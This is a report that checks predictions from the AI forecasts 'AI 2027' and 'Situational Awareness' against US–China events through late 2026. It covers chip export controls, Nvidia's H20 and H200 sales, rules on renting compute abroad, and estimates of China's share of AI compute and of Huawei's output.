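# Geopolitical predictions in compute-based AI scenarios, checked against US–China events of 2024–2026

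## The scenarios and how their claims can be checked

Compute-based AI scenarios are forecasts that start from an estimate of how many chips AI developers will have in a given year, then work out what AI systems will be able to do and how governments will respond. Two are widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay from June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, in April 2025. It is a dated story about the next few years. In both, the United States and China compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and much depends on who has the chips and who steals from whom. As of early December 2026, enough of their dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what the two countries did.

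### Who wrote them, and how

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) alongside the essay. He therefore stood to gain if others came to share his expectations.

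Aschenbrenner drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and what he called "SF-gossip". His core argument relies on "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. Better algorithms add another half an order of magnitude by getting more out of the same chips. The product of the two is effective compute, which at those rates grows tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. (His own total for the four years after GPT-4 was about 100,000-fold, higher than these rounded rates give.) A jump of that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another by 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.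 He assumes this timetable in his chapters on China and Washington.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also extrapolated trends, and they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading American company races on and one in which it slows down.

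For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied heavily on extrapolating straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and they consider that part substantially better grounded than what comes after. They had no trend to extrapolate for when a Chinese leader will decide to take over AI research, and on questions like that they had only war games and their own judgment. The China passages therefore probably deserve less confidence than the chip numbers, even when both are for the same date. Kokotajlo and Lifland warned readers that "much of this is guesswork".

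Kokotajlo had a track record in forecasting. His August 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted that the US would impose sweeping controls on AI chip exports in mid-2024; it did so in late 2022. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the essay's date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

### Why compute comes first

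Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Analysts can count it years before anyone knows what models trained on it can do. Models have improved regularly enough with each tenfold increase in effective compute for Aschenbrenner to project future progress from the trend. Compute also suits scenarios about rival states, because chips are physical goods whose export a government can stop.

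A model's scale is commonly measured by the total FLOP used to train it, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In their story, the leading company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, has data centers that could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times as much. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same total performance.

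Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute roughly half of current AI progress to chips and half to better algorithms. RAND, an American research organization, estimates the yearly gain from algorithms at about threefold, which is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude. Theft matters so much in both scenarios because a country short of chips can make up part of the shortfall by stealing others' algorithms.

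It can do so in several ways. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same compute. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, and RAND points out that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers let anyone download the file, which makes the model "open-weight". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, and so gains some of that model's abilities without needing its weights.

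A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it.

### From chips to confrontation

*AI 2027* starts with US export controls, which ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a license for it. These controls and weak support from Beijing leave China with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, does impressive work with what it has but trails OpenBrain by about six months. China's General Secretary then begins to nationalize AI research, bringing companies or their work under state ownership or direct command, and to gather chips and researchers at a single site, the Centralized Development Zone. China still falls behind on algorithms, and in February 2027 its spies steal the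 weights of OpenBrain's best model. Washington adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both sides move forces around Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner predicted much the same chain of events, but he worried about a different step. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he guessed that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, which would hardly stop them, and he thought China might well outbuild the United States in the end. He thought America's lead depended on algorithmic secrets, which could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. American labs would be years ahead if they guarded those secrets, but he expected the secrets to leak within 12 to 24 months. Fear of Chinese espionage and of the technology itself would then push Washington into what he called The Project,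 a government AGI effort that he expected by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project* he allowed that it might look less like nationalization than like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He also argued that such a project was necessary, but his claim that it will happen is a prediction that can be checked against events.

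A deep and lasting Chinese chip shortage would support *AI 2027* and count against Aschenbrenner's fear that China will outbuild the United States. A Chinese lag of only a few months would fit *AI 2027* as written. It would also fit Aschenbrenner's account if American secrets leaked, but would fit it poorly if Chinese labs developed the algorithms themselves, because he thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

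Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, later used similar reasoning in its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026. The paper describes an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens chip controls and curbs Chinese distillation of American models, and a near tie if it does not. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for these measures and has a commercial interest in them, since they would shield the models it sells from Chinese competition. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objected in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company considers only two futures and assumes that transformative AI is about two years away.

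### What earlier reviewers found

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real events relative to the scenario, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they estimated that events moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

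That number depends a good deal on the averaging method. The mean over all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that compute would not outweigh the measures of what AI can do, and got 58% to 66%. Results for single predictions also depend on which trajectory is used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one they originally published, which contained an error.

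The AI Futures Project also checked the story's qualitative statements. The scenario had OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind, but the project found a lead of 0 to 2 months among the top American companies. One reader complained that the review did not name the leader, and doubted that there was one, since different companies were ahead in different areas. Either way, the error affects the geopolitics, because a single clear leader gives Chinese spies one target and Washington one company to take over. Both tasks change when several companies are nearly level.

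The 2025 chapters contain very little about China, so the 65% measures the speed of AI progress and provides almost no information about the two governments. The grading first covered China in August 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped some expired predictions and changed how they estimated others, so the rise from 65% is partly due to the change in method. They judged the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, "more of a miss". They wrote that they are not China experts but would probably have heard if the government had consolidated the country's AI projects. They thought the six-month lag "basically right", because one index of benchmark results showed a gap of about seven months. They still considered 12% of world compute reasonable but admitted that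 they had no great sense of the true figure. They left DeepCent's computing budget ungraded for lack of data. The list of posts on the AI Futures Project's blog shows no further grading up to late November.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written in April by a forecaster at the firm, lists parallels between the scenario and the news, including the hacking skill of new models and a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast. The forecaster conceded that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many details were right. The list illustrates this difficulty, since one match pairs a Pentagon contract of July 2025 with a passage that the list places in early 2026 but *AI 2027* places in late 2026. The forecaster had seen so little involving China that they took the past year as evidence against a major Chinese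 role.

Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) reviews the predictions in *Situational Awareness*. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing, Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini challenged the results in two rounds. The review found that most of the specifics on China were right, including Chinese 7-nanometer chips, espionage and the Communist Party's growing awareness of AI's importance. It also found that Aschenbrenner had not foreseen that Chinese labs would innovate on their own and that open models would thrive. A reader then built a second scorecard, again with Claude gathering much of the evidence, and counted three predictions on track, two unresolved and one wrong, which was that open models would fade. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks because the same family of models searched much the same web pages for both, so an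 error in one could easily recur in the other.

More troublingly, reviewers disagree about whether the Chinese leadership has woken up. Harris credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that it would, but five months later Kokotajlo and colleagues found that "China Wakes Up" had not happened. Some commenters on Harris's post also doubt that it has. One saw no arms race at all, and another pointed out that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be odd for a government rushing to reach AGI. Much of the dispute disappears if "waking up" is replaced with something outsiders could observe, such as a forced merger of companies or an order to pool their chips.

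### Four verdicts

It makes sense to grade individual, observable claims rather than whole scenarios, because each scenario describes only one likely path. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs "one of many possible futures", and 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. A single missed or matched event is therefore weak evidence about a scenario as a whole. Many claims are also conditional. Aschenbrenner forecast an American lead of several years if labs kept their secrets, so a shorter lead does not refute him if they did not.

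Dates are harder to check, because if AI is advancing at 75% of the scenario's pace, perhaps the political events should come later too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adjusts the technical dates in this way, estimating that at 65% of the pace, the automation of coding would come in 2028 instead of early 2027. At 75% of the pace, "China Wakes Up" would move from mid-2026, about 15 months after publication, to December 2026, 20 months after. The printed date still decides whether a claim was right, because a forecast whose dates move whenever events run late can never fail. But the adjusted date is worth knowing when a claim has missed narrowly, since the leaders in the scenario react to AI and not to the calendar.

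A claim *held* if the event, or something close to it in kind and size, happened by the predicted date. The predicted six-month lag is a fair example, since the measured gap was about seven months. A claim *failed* if its date has passed and the event is missing from public records that would have shown it. The prediction that a state-run merger of Chinese AI research would start by mid-2026 failed by this test, because a merger of that size would be hard to hide. If a claim has several parts, each needs its own verdict.

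Claims dated 2027 or later are *not yet due*, however strong the signs in either direction. The Project is one of them.

Some claims cannot be checked from public evidence, even after their deadlines have passed. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. Competent spies leave no public trace, and a Chinese lab that catches up may have stolen the method or found it independently, so neither a lack of reported theft nor Chinese success can show whether he was right.

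## US chip export controls from 2022 to November 2026

In *AI 2027*, US export controls are still in force in mid-2026, and China relies on smuggled chips, older chips it can still buy, and domestic chips about three years behind the best from Taiwan. Aschenbrenner also assumed the controls would stay, although he expected them to do little more than raise Chinese labs' costs. Neither text describes the US loosening the controls to let China buy much better chips. In December 2025, President Trump said he would do this by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. By the measure used in the rules, the H200 has more than six times the performance of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after Washington tightened the rules in October 2023.

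### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls. A company that wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a license, and each rule sets out how officials review applications. Officials refuse nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each one on its merits under "case-by-case" review. The US government can therefore allow or block sales by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

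Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The controls reach Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

The main test for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Including the bit length makes it possible to compare chips that work on numbers of different lengths.

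BIS has separate rules for the machines that make chips, because a ban on finished chips would achieve less if China could produce its own. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a license to supply American tools to Chinese factories for making advanced chips, and Americans have needed one to help those factories. BIS later restricted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

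### Chips designed to fit the rules

The rule of October 7, 2022 covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept essentially all of the H100's processing performance for AI work but cut the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links lengthen training. Good engineers can recover part of the lost time, and the H800 was a much better training chip than US officials probably wanted China to have.

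BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to trigger the controls. The new rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, to stop sellers from getting around the limit with many small, powerful chips in place of a large one. It also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might pass.

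Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits. Its TPP of about 2,370 is just under 2,400, where the 2023 rule's lower tier of restrictions began for a chip of its density. The rule didn't limit link speed or memory speed, so Nvidia kept the full link speed and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models, because generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

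| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | License needed since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | License needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

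On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers had until then been able to buy abroad and attach to Chinese processors. It also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 companies on its Entity List, which names firms that Americans may not supply without a license. Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip to China.

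### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with few restrictions for close allies, quantity limits for most other countries and a continued ban for China and other arms-embargoed states. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It published the formal repeal 18 months later.

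The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor on direct sales to China. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia by letter that the company would need a license to sell its H20 chip there. Nvidia disclosed this to investors and wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had built for Chinese customers and components it had ordered. In July, the company said officials had assured it that they would grant the licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. The government published no regulation for the payment, and lawyers doubted its legality because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

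The arrangement had little effect. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025 because the large Chinese orders it expected did not arrive.

### The H200 decision

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It belongs to the Hopper generation, the one before the Blackwell chips that American companies were then installing. Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China.

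BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 fits within these limits, and the main Blackwell chips exceed them. An exporter must show that the sale will not cause shortages in the United States and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers.

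The 25% became an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the tariff. This route probably had a legal purpose, since a tariff on imports avoids the constitutional problem raised by the H20 payment.

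Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deliveries took much longer. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) added that Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

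*AI 2027* sets its passage on China's chip shortage in mid-2026. At that point Blackwell chips were still banned and almost no H200s had reached China, so the scenario was right that controls would still restrict China's supply. Its remark about China buying older chips is also a fair description of an H200 license. It did not foresee that US officials would decide how old those chips had to be and, by mid-2026, relax the limit to allow newer ones.

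### Beijing's limits on purchases

In the scenarios, Washington restricts the supply of American chips and China wants them. Since mid-2025, however, Chinese authorities have repeatedly discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington allowed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, including that it could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China.

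Beijing treated the H200 similarly but did not block it completely. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American license is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside mainland China. By then, shipping an H200 to China required both an American export license and a Chinese import license, and officials in both countries decided case by case.

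In November, Reuters reported that several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. According to AsiaOne, Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. The figure of 600,000 seems inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. If that included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier sales are unlikely to explain the gap, since Kessler had described exports up to mid-July as minimal. Either most of the chips had not yet been counted as sales or the Reuters report overstates their number.

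Beijing's refusal of available chips fits poorly with *AI 2027*, in which weak government support contributes to China's shortage but the state does not turn chips away. Refusing them makes more sense if the government expects a long contest and fears that Washington will cut off supplies again, because it then has good reason to guarantee its own chipmakers a market.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that were barred from buying Blackwell chips could still rent them in data centers outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Controls on chip shipments did not stop this because only the results of the computation entered China.

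There was also confusion over chips that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that advanced chips need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company is based in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times wrote that Chinese firms might have bought Blackwell chips without licenses for as long as 18 months, but Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. The confusion probably goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that after May 2025 it was unclear which of the rule's provisions still applied.

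BIS addressed rentals in a rule that it filed on November 16, 2026 and that took effect three days later. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), follows a recent executive order in writing "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence". Its main provisions are these:

- Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.
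- A data center that starts serving such companies after it has received its chips needs a license too. One that was already serving them must obtain a license within 90 days, or by about mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a license, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
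- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to show a foreign factory such as TSMC that their designs fall outside the controls.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally repealed, including its control on model weights.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. The limit applies to the total across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

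The rule has two large loopholes. Officials will review applications case by case, so a friendly administration could approve many of them. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. The same chips can also train language models, and inspectors may struggle to tell which task the chips are doing. The effect on existing rentals won't be known at least until the 90 days are over.

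### A dispute inside the administration

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts such rules itself and then asks other departments for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that the wording showed that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Commerce had obstructed action on Megaspeed, which his department and others had sought for months.

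The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales. The story relies on three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. It fits Bessent's complaint that Commerce was the more permissive department, but officials who lose a dispute also have reasons to talk to reporters. Faster approvals alone would not show that officials broke any rule, since the January policy allowed the sales.

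A scandal at Nvidia made the dispute more urgent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump for looser controls, resigned as chief executive in November over his relationships. One was with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Justice Department said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

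### Nvidia's halt

On November 17, while Huang was out of office, interim chief executive Colette Kress reported the $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China. According to AsiaOne, she then told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included none. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

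The new rule probably does not explain Nvidia's halt in AI chip sales to China, although BIS had filed it only the day before. Direct sales already needed licenses, and the rule mainly targets rentals. Beijing's import limits and the mood in Congress are both plausible reasons. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was causing "major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026), and the company created a board committee to oversee export controls the same day. Because the halt is Nvidia's own decision and the January licensing policy remains in effect, sales could resume without a new rule.

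Congress may remove that possibility. At least four bills on chip exports were pending in mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on December 3 that Congress could attach such measures to the annual defense bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. The head of one AI safety advocacy group estimated a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the measures will pass.

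On the same day, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, probably after Nvidia's customers had resold them. He said the company had new software to help locate its chips, but that not every customer or country would accept it. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

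### The argument over selling to China

Huang argues that a ban on sales would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warns that restrictions could help Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, build a protected market. Developers who write their software for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, so China would stay dependent on an American supplier for as long as Nvidia sold there. Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". At the December hearing, Huang defended only sales of older generations, and only with the government's permission. Nvidia earns money from every such sale, and the government was due to earn 25%.

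Opponents care more about what Chinese labs could do with the chips in the next year or two. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, McGuire argued that export controls are the only American tool that can slow Chinese AI, and that the H200 decision could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic's commercial interest is the opposite of Nvidia's.

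Opposition in Congress to chip sales to China comes from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Republican senator Katie Britt called Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's position on older chips "totally unacceptable". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

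Much of the disagreement is about whether access to American chips would make China invest less in its own. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection, treated this as an open question for 2026, but would bet that sales would do more to help Chinese companies compete than to weaken the incentive to invest. So far Beijing has kept most of the permitted H200s out of the mainland, so Chinese chipmakers have a protected market even though an American chip is legally on offer. This weakens the argument from dependence, since a government that foresees dependence can refuse the chips. It also means that the risk McGuire estimated, assuming large deliveries, had mostly not materialized when Nvidia stopped shipping.

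## China's computing power and what the controls did to it

In *AI 2027*, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best from Taiwan.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, modeled chip production and who would get the chips. It projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, with China's share roughly flat at 12% to 13%. The share owned by four big Chinese internet companies would fall from 9% to 8%, but Dean expected Washington to enforce its controls poorly, so smugglers would supply many other Chinese buyers. Dean also credited China with about half of the chips in the "rest of the world", because many of those are in Malaysia and Singapore and probably serve Chinese users. On the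 forecast's growth path, the world would have had about 27 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and China's 12% share would be a little over 3 million.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner saw chip supply as much less of a constraint on China. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he wrote that "7nm is enough!" He thought Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, a difference a determined government could afford. He was unsure how many chips China could make, but saw a good chance of large-scale production within a few years. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters before chips did, which gave China an advantage because it had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has.

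### China's share of the world's compute

Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border to reach their users. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks them through customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, but China's share of compute is lower because its chips are weaker on average.

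Other estimates look inconsistent with this at first. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) said Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI thought chip designers had sold worldwide. ChinaTalk added up every channel through which Chinese companies get compute:

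| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. In ChinaTalk's data, legal imports and Huawei's chips make up about 6% of the world total. Epoch AI's ownership count covers only those sources and gives a similar share, 5%. Adding chips from smaller Chinese designers raises ChinaTalk's share to 7%, then smuggled chips raise it to 9% and rented chips to 14%. The customs figure of 10% covers chips located in China, so it is close, as expected, to the 9% share before rented chips are added.

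The estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI. A second, more independent ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute China's AI developers and users need, rather than counting chips, and also got 2.8 million. Its author admitted to a good deal of guesswork and warned that the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to match. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, slightly below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

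The 12% forecast in *AI 2027* is therefore consistent with the evidence. It lies between the estimates with and without rented chips, and Dean's method counted some chips abroad. But the estimates are so uncertain that 9% or 20% would also fit, so the evidence supports the forecast only fairly weakly.

### Huawei, SMIC and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs the chips that provide most of China's domestic AI compute, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, increasingly manufactures them. In a September 2026 study of whether Huawei can catch up by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less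 than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the upper end of the error range. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis also got 4% for 2026, even with the generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

Aschenbrenner was probably right that China could make plenty of 7-nanometer processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its capacity for them. But China is short of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington restricted six months after his essay appeared. Chinese companies had by then stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

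The effects are visible in what Huawei makes. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI thinks that:

- 750,000 are a version of the new Ascend 950 that uses slower, ordinary memory. It suits the stage of running a model in which the chip reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed.
- 430,000 are older Ascend 910C chips with foreign memory from the stockpile or from smugglers.
- 240,000 are a faster version of the 950 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
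- 80,000 are the same faster version with smuggled memory.

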